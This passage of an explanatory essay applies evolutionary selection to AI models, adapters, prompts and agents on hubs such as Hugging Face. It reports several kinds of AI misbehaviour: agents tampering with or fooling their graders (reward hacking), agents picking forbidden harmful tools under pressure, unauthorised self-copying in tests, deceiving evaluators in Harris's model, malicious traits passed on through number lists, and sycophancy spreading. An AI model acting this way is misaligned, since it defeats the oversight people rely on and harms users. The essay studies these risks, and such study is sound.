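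What counts as performing well depends on the other models. Each test example has a limited amount of credit, and the models that solve it share the credit between them:

fitness = sum over all examples of (capacity × own score / total score of all models in the archive)

If an archive holds twenty models and each example has a capacity of 1, an example that all twenty solve is worth 0.05 to each model. An example that only one model solves is worth 1 to that model, as much as twenty examples that all twenty solve. The program chooses the first parent by this measure and the second by "attraction", which is high for a model that succeeds where the first parent fails.

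Abrantes and colleagues tested their method of evolving models by merging on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Starting from random parameters, it clearly beat other merging methods. It roughly matched a standard evolutionary algorithm that doesn't merge, with about one hour of computing instead of fifteen. Adding merging to an ordinary genetic algorithm helped early on, but the algorithm then settled on a worse solution than it reached without merging. Merging works best on parents that differ, and every merge makes the population more alike. In the authors' method, competition for limited credit kept the archive of models varied enough for merging to stay useful.

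Both experiments are breeding in the strict sense, because people chose the tests, the amount of credit and the rule for entering the archive, even though a program picked the parents. A model hub has no rule that rewards models for being different. If its users mostly merge models that are already popular, the merges will probably become more alike, and a fault in a popular parent will probably appear in many of them.

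The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Mergenetic, a software library that makes evolutionary merging accessible to practitioners outside research laboratories. It also reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to guess which weights are worth testing, can find competitive merges with far fewer tests.

### Learning from another model's output

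Developers often train one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. They may do this to give a small model some of a large model's skill, or because good human examples are expensive. The developer copies only the teacher's text, not its parameters. One would expect the student to pick up what the text displays, such as a style or a way of solving problems, and a careful developer could read the text first and remove anything unwanted.

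Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that reading training text is not enough to tell what a model will learn from it. They told a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on number lists from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

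Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with a worse trait, using a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's number lists. Students trained on these lists gave harmful or hostile answers to about a tenth of a set of open questions, while the comparison models almost never did.

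The trait generally did not pass between a teacher and a student that came from different base models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had started from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Loving owls corresponds to a small shift in the teacher's parameters, and that shift slightly changes everything the teacher produces, including numbers. A student with the same starting parameters that learns to reproduce those changes will tend to shift in the same direction. They prove this for a single, sufficiently small training step. A student with different starting parameters would learn to imitate the same numbers through an unrelated shift, so it doesn't acquire the trait.

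The conditions were artificial, because the student trained only on the output of one teacher with one strong trait. Developers usually mix text from many sources, which may dilute the effect. But models with shared ancestry are easy to find on a model hub, where many models descend from a few base models. If the developer in the opening example used her over-agreeable model to write practice dialogues, and someone fine-tuned the company's original model on them, the habit could spread even though no parameters were copied from her model. Deleting every flattering sentence from the dialogues might not prevent this.

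### Prompts, memories and tools

Prompts, memory files and tools are text or program code, so they can be copied without training or special hardware, even between models with no shared ancestor. A prompt written for one company's model will usually have some effect on another's, so copying can carry a trait between model families that could never be merged. The size of the effect varies, however. The tools and working habits that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents evolved helped a newer model a great deal on one benchmark and hardly at all on another.

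A person can rewrite a prompt by hand, or a program can rewrite it repeatedly. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a press account of the April paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, mentions two systems, Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, that improve prompts by repeated variation and selection. Researchers have used similar methods to search for jailbreak prompts, which get a model to ignore its safety rules.

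An AI agent can pass on what it has learned through its memory file, which biological inheritance mostly doesn't allow. If an agent works out how to get past a login page, it can write the method into the file, and every copy that starts with this file will have the method. Biologists call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Müller and colleagues count it among the reasons why AI could evolve faster than living things have. Copies would inherit a mistaken conclusion, or a habit of telling a particular customer what he wants to hear, just as readily.

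Agents can each have their own copy of a tool, or they can share one. If a thousand agents each hold a copy of a program for searching the web, somebody can alter one copy, and the altered version may spread. If they all call the same program on one company's server, the company can change the program for all of them at once. No variants compete in that case, so the change is better thought of as a change in the agents' environment than as evolution.

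### Family resemblance on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to measure inheritance across a whole hub, collecting the public records of 1.86 million models. Each record has short labels for details such as the licence, languages and task, and may list the model's parent. About two thirds of the models also have a model card, a page of documentation for users.

To see how much relatives have in common, they treated each model's labels as a small document and counted its terms, giving less weight to terms that appear on nearly every model. This turns a model into a list of numbers, v, and the similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

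similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| × |v₂|)

The result is 1 when two models have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Laufer and colleagues also tried two other measures and repeated all three on the text of the model cards. They found the same general pattern.

Models from the same family were much more alike than models paired at random. Surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than either resembled their parent. Random copying errors would produce the reverse. If each child changed a random tenth of its parent's traits, it would keep 90% of them, but two siblings would have only about 81% of them in common. For siblings to be closer, the children must be changing in the same direction.

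In about 320,000 pairs of a parent model and a child model derived from it, 15% had different licences. The changes were mostly from restrictive or commercial licences, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, towards permissive ones, and some may break the terms of the parent's licence. Models that list many languages tend to have children that list one or a few, most often English. The parent's model card, which documents the model, is on average about twice as long as the child's, and about 30% of derived models have cards labelled as automatically generated.

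Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drifts", a confusing term because drift in evolutionary biology is change due to chance, and these trends are strongly directional. They interpret the trends as responses to pressure from the market and from the habits of open-source developers. That may well be right, but it doesn't mean the trends are due to selection. In the Price equation, a consistent difference between parents and children belongs in the second term. Selection would mean that models with permissive licences leave more descendants than models with restrictive ones, and comparing parents with their own children cannot establish that.

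Software could also explain part of the resemblance between siblings. A company writes its own labels and documentation for a new base model, but many people who fine-tune it use the same few programs, which fill in labels and model cards automatically. Their models would then have similar descriptions even if they behaved quite differently. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the hub's forms affect what developers report.

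The study's largest limitation is that it did not examine the parameters or run the models, so it can't show whether behaviour passes from parent to child. It relies on developers to name the parent, and it counts models of different sizes that one company released together as unrelated. The similarity analysis excludes merges and uses only fine-tunes. A student model that learned from another model's output isn't recorded as that model's child, so this kind of census would miss subliminal learning.

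The hub has grown since then. Wu and colleagues' count from February 2026 is over 40% higher, though they studied popularity rather than descent. Laufer and colleagues expect that if merging becomes more common, the separate families could suddenly join into one network in which nearly every model is related to every other.

### Whole systems or their parts

Boudry and Friederich say that sharing through such a network weakens natural selection. In their textbook case, inheritance is vertical, so each individual gets its traits from a few parents in the previous generation. Horizontal transmission passes traits between members of the same generation, and oblique transmission passes them on from older individuals who are not parents. Companies borrow from rivals and from older products all the time, and Boudry and Friederich expect AI to be especially "promiscuous" where developers publish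 their models. They add that designers make large changes at once, whereas textbook evolution proceeds mostly by small steps.

Müller and colleagues think the same sharing speeds up evolution. According to Brighter Side, they compare adapters, merges and borrowed code to the exchange of genes between bacteria, which saves a lineage from waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a further step they envisage, in which a language model predicts what functions it would need to survive and replicate, then finds and incorporates suitable code. That step is a conjecture about future systems, although people already share adapters and merges.

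These positions conflict less than they appear to, because one is about how well natural selection explains what happens and the other is about how fast a population adapts. If a language model used foresight to look for useful code, adaptation would be fast, but the process would be less Darwinian by Boudry and Friederich's standards. The positions still conflict over whether selection itself gets weaker, and the answer depends on what one considers to be the thing selected.

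Suppose ten agents each have room for one adapter, and two of them have an adapter, X, that makes them agree too readily. The owners of these two each persuade one other owner to switch to X. The share of agents with X rises from 20% to 40%, even though no agent has been copied or shut down.

If the population consists of agents, there was no selection, because every agent is still there and counts as its own single descendant. The covariance term in the Price equation is therefore zero, and the second term accounts for the entire rise of 0.2. If the population consists of adapters, each of the two copies of X has left two copies, two rival adapters have left none and the other six have left one each. The covariance term is now 0.2 and the second term is zero, so the entire rise is due to selection among adapters.

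Boudry and Friederich are therefore right about whole systems. When anyone can copy a successful agent's best part, the agent loses its advantage over its rivals, and agents differ less, so selection has less to act on. Müller and colleagues are right about components, which can spread even when the systems that contain them have not outcompeted their rivals. Sharing can also combine separate improvements. If one lineage has acquired a better memory and another a better way of editing files, an exchange can put both into one agent immediately. Without the exchange, one lineage would have to develop the other's improvement independently.

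Exchanging components also causes problems, in both bacteria and AI. LMU Munich's *How bacteria domesticate foreign DNA* (2026) calls gene transfer a "double-edged sword" because it lets microbes gain traits rapidly but also brings foreign genes into a cell that did not evolve with them. Parameters in merged models conflict for a similar reason. Swapping parts often breaks a trait that depends on many of them working together, and this probably includes a drive for dominance that needs planning, memory and concealment. But a trait contained in one adapter or one paragraph of a prompt survives the swap. Sharing components therefore makes it harder for Hendrycks's selfish agents to evolve but easier for a simple bad habit to spread.

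The view from the component's side is the "selfish gene" view of the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which the gene persists and the organism is temporary. Boudry and Friederich know this view well but consider it misleading where people do the selecting. Saying that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving the dog floppy ears adds nothing to saying that people like floppy ears. This argument is convincing for ears, which breeders can see, but less convincing for a trait that nobody knows about, such as one that arrived through a list of numbers, because no one's preference for that trait can explain its spread.

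People select both whole AI systems and their parts, and they may confuse the two. For example, a firm that finds its email agent too agreeable can shut the agent down, which removes one whole system. But the merged model and the prompt the firm used to build the agent stay on the hub, where other people keep copying them.

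## Who controls the copying of components

Control over copying consists of four powers: deciding whether to permit a copy, seeing that a copy exists and what it came from, stopping a running copy, and withdrawing a component and all its descendants from use. Shutting down an agent uses only the third. A breeder who keeps her dogs in locked kennels has all four. With AI components, different parties usually hold different powers, and for many components nobody has the power to withdraw them.

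In the table, the developer made the component, the deploying firm builds it into a product, and the user either uses that product or downloads the component directly. A party's own copies are those on machines it controls.

| | Closed weights | Open weights | Adapters and merges | Prompts, memories and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Permit, see, stop, withdraw | Permit, until publication | Permit, until publication | Permit, until others have them; all four for a tool on its own server |
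| Model hub | None | Permit and see, for downloads from the hub | Permit and see, for downloads from the hub | Permit and see, for downloads from the hub |
| Cloud or hardware provider | Stop, on machines it runs | Stop, on machines it runs | Stop, on machines it runs | Stop the agents that use them, on machines it runs |
| Deploying firm | Stop, for its own agents | Permit, see and stop, for its own copies | Permit, see and stop, for its own copies | Permit, see and stop, for its own copies |
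| User | None | Permit, see and stop, for her own copies | Permit, see and stop, for her own copies | Permit, for any text she can read |
| Agent | None, unless security fails | Permit, if it can reach the files and a machine | Permit, if it can reach the files and a machine | Permit, if it can write files or start other agents |

A company can withdraw a model from everyone only if it has kept the model's files to itself. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively. Three days later the company began replacing it with the earlier version, which it could do for everyone because it controlled the machines that served the model. But if someone else had trained a model on the flattering answers, OpenAI could not have recalled that model.

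A cloud company can switch off any machine it rents out, but it often doesn't know which models its customers run. A company that sells chips normally can't even switch them off once the buyer has them. Staff at a model hub can see more, though much of it is what developers choose to declare. They can count a model's downloads, but they can't follow a file from one private computer to the next.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

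An open-weight model runs without any contact with its developer. Once someone has downloaded the files, the developer has no technical means of deleting them and often doesn't know who that person is. Asking people to delete the files is unlikely to work, because anyone who keeps a copy can make more. Suppose 10,000 people have the model and each is, independently, 99.9% likely to delete it on request. On average ten copies would survive, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 22,000.

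A model's modified descendants are harder to find than its exact copies. A program can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, but changing a single parameter produces a completely different hash. Fine-tuning, quantization and merging all change parameters. Researchers can instead compare two models' parameters for signs of shared descent, but they need both models' files, and a firm that runs a model privately doesn't have to publish its files.

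Most developers also give up any legal claim to control copying. Permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, make up over 60% of the licences that *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found on Hugging Face. These licences let anyone copy, alter and republish the model, and the Apache text describes its copyright permission as irrevocable. A stricter licence gives a developer grounds to sue people who break it, but only if she can identify them.

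The same permanence protects people who build on open models. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, on which many other models were based, and programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working. Volunteers put up a mirror, noting that they had no connection to Runway. The mirror helped everyone who depended on the model, but the same thing would have happened if Runway had deleted the page because of a dangerous fault.

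### Removal and gating

A hub can still remove a model from its own site. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, published GPT-4chan, a language model he had fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously racist section of the message board 4chan. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads, but people who already had the files kept them. The documentation for Text Generation Web UI, a popular program for running models at home, later included a note that the model was gone from Hugging Face, with links to copies elsewhere.

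The removal probably still had an effect. Fewer people will find and build on a model that they have to search for, so its fitness falls even though it doesn't die out. A hub therefore has some control over how fast a component spreads, but not over whether it survives.

Gating is a milder restriction. The model stays on the hub, but people who want it must identify themselves and accept the developer's terms, and the developer may approve each request by hand. This gives the developer back some control over who copies the model and some ability to see who has done so. It works only as long as everyone who gets the files keeps them private. Meta tried its own gate in February 2023, offering the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted them on 4chan for anyone to download.

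### Ranking as control

Hub staff also influence copying indirectly when they decide how to list models. Hugging Face computes a trending score for each model and uses it for ranking on the site. Ranking by another measure would direct newcomers to different models. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

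The sorting rule can strongly affect how evenly developers build on equally good models. Suppose two such models have one descendant each, and every new developer picks one to build on with a probability equal to its share of the descendants so far. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. In the long run every split between the two is equally likely, so half the time one model ends up with more than three quarters of the descendants. If developers ignore the counts and pick at random, each model ends up with about half. If the list exaggerates the leader's advantage, so that the odds follow the square of the number of descendants, one model eventually gets every new descendant. Chance determines which model leads in all these cases, but the hub's staff affect how lopsided the result is when they choose the sorting rule, even if they have no favourite.

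Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested a similar process with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 people chose among 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw no download counts. The others were split into eight groups and saw only their own group's counts. Visible counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict, and both effects were stronger when the songs appeared in order of downloads. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Developers have more at stake than someone choosing a free song, and they can test a model before building on it. But Kahana and colleagues found strong fine-tunes with hardly any downloads, which suggests that many people don't test the alternatives.

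Leaderboards give their owners more direct influence, because the owners choose the tests. Hugging Face's staff chose the tests for its Open LLM Leaderboard, and so set a selection criterion for thousands of developers they didn't employ. After merged models crowded the top of the leaderboard, the staff hid them by default. In March 2025 the company retired the leaderboard, partly out of concern that it was encouraging people to improve models in irrelevant directions.

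Software defaults can spread a model without users choosing it from a list. If a programmer using Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, asks it to judge the mood of a text without naming a model, the library downloads one that its maintainers picked. Such a default can make a model very common in running systems, so wide use doesn't show that anyone compared the model with others.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

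Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, may soon gain the power to remove, gate and rank models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. On 3 September 2026 it confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal has not closed, and in November Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* still gave the first half of 2027 as the expected date. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries are routine for large mergers and may not lead to any action.

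If the deal closes, Nvidia will add the powers of a hub to those it already has as a hardware provider and developer. It has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face and describes itself as the largest contributor there. The deal would not let it withdraw models that people have downloaded or stop copies running on chips it has sold. Nvidia would, however, run the lists on which its own models compete with everyone else's, and this is the change that matters most for selection.

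In Nvidia's announcement, chief executive Jensen Huang promised that the hub would keep supporting models from every builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. He made no promise about how the hub would rank models or decide which to remove. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) treats whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products as an open question. Nvidia could do so without breaking either promise. Commenters cited in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) point out that Nvidia could make models on the hub run fastest on its own hardware. Developers would then have a reason to copy the versions that suit Nvidia's chips, and fewer new models would be built from the others.

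The Indian Express also expects rival chip designers to become less willing to rely on the hub. If they and their partners move their models elsewhere, no single company will dominate ranking, but the record of which models were built from which will be spread over several sites and even harder to follow. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has called the concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", and *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before the sale. But an analyst at S&P Global told Axios that the hub probably needs more funding to grow. Nvidia says it can help improve safety and model evaluation, and better checks on uploads would help overseers see what is being shared.

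The promises also depend on who runs Nvidia. Huang's resignation in November 2026 raised doubts about the company's commitment to open models, though he returned less than two weeks later. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026) puts his stake at roughly 3.6%, without special voting shares, so he could not hold the company to a policy on his own after leaving.

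### How far agents copy themselves

People usually decide what to copy from a hub, but agents can also start other agents. In the most common case, an operator lets an agent divide a large job among sub-agents. Each sub-agent gets its own prompt, but they typically all call the same model, and they stop when the job is done. The operator has permitted these copies and can log and stop them.

An agent may copy itself because someone tells it to. If it runs on an open-weight model, it needs to copy its files, including the model weights, to another machine and run them there. When a person supplies the machine and the passwords, this takes little more than the ordinary skills of a coding agent. An agent that runs on a closed model can copy only its prompt, memories and code. The copy still depends on the developer's servers, so the developer can stop it by closing the account it uses, if someone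 notices it.

Keeping a copy running without human help is much harder than making one, because the copy has to obtain computing power, pay for it, recover from faults and survive people's attempts to shut it down. If an agent with open weights could do all this, people would no longer decide whether to permit copies, and they could stop it only by finding the machines it was using.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures the abilities a model would need to replicate itself. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new machines and keeping them running there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when only the hardest versions were used. A task counts as solved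 if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts would score about 52%. The models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that kept running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that the success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It said models were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions, because the tests were simplified and controlled. The 60% is also a success rate for individual tasks. If an escape took four steps in a row and each worked 60% of the time, all four would work only 13% of the time, although an agent that could retry a failed step would do better.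 The institute's caveat is less reassuring now, because it applied to the models of 2025 and models have become considerably more capable since then. Müller and colleagues cite two papers, from 2025 and 2026, in which AI systems copied themselves in tests, in one case without being explicitly told to and in the other without authorisation.

These tests measure what agents can do, not whether they would do it unasked. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests willingness using simulated tools, so nothing can actually spread. Each scenario offers an agent a safe tool and a harmful one for the same job, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. The safe tool returns only error messages, and the researchers add pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Self-proliferation is one of four areas of risk in the test, alongside cybersecurity, biological weapons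 and chemical weapons. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% for choosing harmful tools. o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tools had innocuous names, though their descriptions and the warnings stayed the same.

These aggregate scores don't measure how often agents copied themselves. An agent that obeyed the warning could not finish its task, so the scores show how readily a model breaks a rule to get a job done. They are not evidence that it wants to spread. Unsanctioned copying may therefore be more likely to start with an agent that is trying to finish its work, and whose operator has let it start new machines, than with one that is trying to survive.

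## How competition could favour traits nobody chose

An unwanted trait could become common among AI components even if everyone who copies them means well. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Components differ in the trait.
2. Copies tend to inherit it.
3. People or programs copy the components that have it more often than those that don't.
4. What they copy most isn't always what people want.
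5. Nobody corrects the difference in time.

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are variation, inheritance and unequal copying. They would spread a useful trait as readily as a harmful one. The result is unwelcome only if the traits that spread differ from the ones people want, and it lasts only if nobody intervenes.

### From 1% to half

Suppose 1% of the models that firms use for customer service agree too readily, and each of these leaves 10% more descendants per round of copying than the other models do. The odds that a randomly chosen model has the habit start at 1 to 99, and every round multiplies them by 1.1:

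odds after n rounds = 1.1^n / 99

| Rounds of copying | Share of models with the habit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 12 | 3% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 36 | 24% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

The share of models with the habit passes half after about 48 rounds, although no single model has changed. Someone who tested one model in the first round and an exact copy of it in the 48th would find the same behaviour both times.

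This takes four years at one round a month, or two days at one an hour. Hendrycks expects that several AI generations could eventually pass within minutes, but generations on model hubs are still long. The family of IBM's Granite model on Hugging Face was only five generations deep. A variant would need about 2.5 times as many descendants as its rivals to grow from a 1% share to half in five rounds. A slight advantage therefore matters more for prompts and memory files, which people and agents can copy many times a day, than for published models.

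The example also assumes that the advantage stays the same as the habit spreads. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of risks from interacting AI systems, describes frequency-dependent selection, in which a behaviour's success depends on how common it already is. For instance, an agent that exploits cooperative agents does well only while there are enough of them to exploit. Such a trait could settle at 5% or 20% of the population without taking over.

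### Inheritance and luck

Components clearly differ, but it is less certain that their copies inherit a given habit reliably enough for competition to spread it. If fine-tuning removes the habit from one copy in twenty, its share in the example levels off at 45%. If fine-tuning removes it from more than one copy in eleven, the habit dies out despite its advantage. Experiments on subliminal learning showed that a trait can pass from one model to another even through lists of numbers, but nobody seems to have measured how often a habit such as easy agreement disappears from one generation of published models to the next.

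Some traits survive alteration better than others, and this difference could determine which traits spread. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, describes the biological version, "survival of the flattest". Suppose one variant makes ten copies per round, but alterations ruin half of them. Another makes only eight, but nine tenths of them still work. The second variant ends each round with 7.2 working copies, compared with 5 for the first, so it spreads faster despite making fewer copies. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect. AI developers alter models constantly, and Qi and colleagues found that safety training often doesn't survive the alteration. Refusals of harmful requests could therefore become rarer than habits that are harder to train out, even if no developer prefers models without refusals.

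The premise that unwanted traits affect copying has the least direct evidence. Results from Kahana and colleagues suggest that a model's behaviour only weakly affects how often people copy it on Hugging Face, though an unwanted trait could still spread alongside one that people notice.

A trait with a real advantage can also disappear by chance. If a single model has the habit and leaves an average of 1.1 descendants per round, with the number varying at random, its line dies out about 82% of the time. Copying on hubs is far more unequal than this calculation assumes, so chance probably matters more there.

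### Parasites in Tierra

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which variation, inheritance and unequal copying produced traits that nobody had chosen. He put one program of 80 instructions in a block of computer memory, and all it did was copy itself into free space. The system occasionally flipped a bit at random. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally the oldest first, though it deleted programs that caused errors sooner. Ray set no task and awarded no scores, so a program succeeded only by leaving copies.

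Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared, too short to contain the copying routine. These parasites reproduced by running a neighbour's copying routine, since Tierra let programs run each other's instructions but not overwrite them. Being shorter, they multiplied faster than their hosts. According to Ray, changing a single bit was enough to produce a parasite, because it made a program miscalculate where its own code ended and copy only the first 45 instructions into its offspring.

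Parasites declined when they became so common that they ran short of hosts. Then hosts evolved that the parasites could not use. Later, some programs captured a parasite's processing time and used it to copy themselves.

None of these programs had a goal, so Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can evolve without anyone intending it. It is much weaker evidence about what will happen to AI components. Ray's programs copied themselves and varied at random, whereas people do most of the copying on a model hub and make most of the changes on purpose. Tierra was also a closed system with nobody in it to notice and remove parasites, so the premise that nobody corrects the difference was true by design. Ray also made parasitism possible by letting programs run each other's code.

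The parasites were also simple. They arose by losing code, and Tierra's programs generally became shorter as they evolved, in one case shrinking to 22 instructions. An AI equivalent might be an agent that cuts its own computing costs by leaving expensive work to tools that other people pay for. A small change to a prompt could conceivably produce that. Concealing a long-term plan from an overseer would require something far more complex than anything that evolved in Tierra.

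### Hendrycks's case for selfishness

Hendrycks's conclusion that selection will favour selfish AI agents is much stronger than anything Tierra supports. He uses "selfish" to describe behaviour, not motive. Male lions, for example, often kill other males' cubs because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would not last, regardless of what the lions felt.

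In his scenario, companies give AI agents broad goals with restrictions. One company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first cannot, so it tends to win. People check the agents' work carefully at first, but they stop after months without needing to correct anything, because checking is slow and their competitors have given it up.

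Hendrycks then lists traits that he expects to emerge repeatedly in different lineages, much as eyes evolved several times in animals. One is usefulness, and another is merely seeming useful. A system could also last longer by being hard to switch off, because a company will more readily drop a system it can remove in an afternoon than one its daily operations depend on. This can happen without the system having any will to survive, just as banks still run decades-old software largely because replacing it is risky. The last trait is power-seeking, since an agent with more money and influence does its owner's work better, which gives the owner reason to keep using it.

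He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned from data and from playing against themselves, and became stronger and more general but harder to understand. Developers accepted the opacity because they wanted the performance, so an unwanted property spread along with a wanted one. Because developers knew about the opacity all along, the example doesn't show that a trait can spread unseen, but it does show that noticing a trait may not stop its spread if giving it up would mean falling behind.

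The argument about restrictions is incomplete, because having more options helps an agent only if the extra options are profitable, and breaking the law also brings fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Hendrycks allows for this when he describes an agent that breaks the law only if the profit exceeds the fine. But an agent that cheats to make its owner richer is still doing what its owner wants. Competition of this kind would favour agents that obey their owners without scruple, which is dangerous for everyone else but very different from agents rebelling against their owners.

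### What buyers and other selectors reward

In Hendrycks's scenario, companies choose the agents, so some of his critics look at what buyers reward. *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, compares each purchase to reproduction. A customer who likes a model buys its successor, and the revenue helps the maker produce more of the same. This favours usefulness, but the post says buyers also reward sycophancy. Armies may select models that are good at killing, but they also place extreme value on obedience, so the post attributes the danger to evil or mistaken people rather than to the models. Harmful traits that people breed on purpose are still chosen traits, as in the domestication dispute.

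The post also describes a pattern in human evolution that it says has no counterpart in AI. Some women may prefer unfaithful men, even though such men are bad for them, because their sons may inherit the behaviour and leave more children. The preference and the trait then spread together. The post is probably right that AI has no counterpart as long as people do the choosing, because a customer's taste in models isn't part of the model. But that may change when AI agents choose which models or tools to use. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites several studies suggesting that AI systems may favour dealing with other AI systems, in some cases simply out of bias. If agents favoured tools made by models like themselves, the preference and the preferred trait could spread together.

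Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, offers a different reason for calm. Animals spit out bitter berries because ancestors with that reaction were less likely to die of poison. Natural selection gave living things many such preferences that help them survive. Language models have no such history. They produce output for other people and take their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen concludes that they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. This is a good reply to anyone who attributes a survival instinct to today's models. It is weaker against Hendrycks, whose claim is about what selection could produce later, because on Heylighen's own account selection produced these drives in animals.

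*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes several layers of selection. The survey compares training, which adjusts an individual model, to the development of a single organism. Developers, consumers and regulators then choose which models to use, copy or ban. These layers can favour different traits. Suppose developers' tests eliminate a tenth of the models that flatter users, but users copy the remaining flatterers 25% more often than other models. Flatterers then have 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 times the success of other models, so they spread even though every developer selected against them.

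The survey also suggests that competition could favour aggression, deception or spite when developers select agents by their performance relative to others, because one agent can then gain from another's loss. Whether such agents become more prone to conflict remains largely an open question, according to the survey. The most relevant experiment it describes is by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), who had populations of language-model agents play a game in which cooperation benefits everyone but each agent can gain by not cooperating. Successful strategies passed to the next generation. Agents based on Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%. The same selection rules produced different results with different models, which is evidence against a general law that competition makes agents selfish.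 But each population used only one model, so the experiment doesn't show which agents would have prevailed if the three had competed directly.

### Deception in Harris's model

Harris mathematically models Hendrycks's worry about merely seeming useful. In his main model, AI systems design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. The possible programs form an infinite branching tree, so no line of descent returns to an earlier design. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors, which may be nothing like it.

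Fitness need not rise in such a world, since every program in a line could design a slightly worse successor. Harris therefore adds two assumptions. Fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and only reproduces itself unchanged. Locked copies preserve the fitness already reached, and the best of them outgrow everything less fit, so the population's average fitness approaches the highest value any program can reach.

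He then divides fitness into two parts:

fitness = contribution from real capability + contribution from deceiving evaluators

In this version, capability and deceptiveness are inherited independently, and neither makes the other easier or harder. The total is highest when both are at their maximum, so selection pushes both to their limits. Suppose capability can bring a program up to 10 units of computing power and deception up to 2 more. A fully capable honest program receives 10 units, and an equally capable deceiver receives 12. If deceivers began as 1% of such a population, they would make up half of it after about 25 rounds. Even a less capable deceiver, with only 9 units from capability, would receive 11 and outgrow the honest program.

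The proof assumes that deception increases fitness. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough and cut off their computing power, deception would reduce fitness and the same reasoning would favour honesty. The result therefore depends on how easily people are fooled, which the model does not estimate.

For this reason Harris would rather base reproduction on an objective criterion, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, than on human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by impressing people. He accepts that they could still exploit flaws in the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A recent case suggests that this is a serious limitation. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a test at OpenAI in which much of the activity of roughly 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.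 The agents were not evolving, but the automated grader did not prevent attempts to cheat. Objective criteria also leave out whatever nobody can score. A coding test can show whether a program runs, but not whether the agent that wrote it will be honest with a customer.

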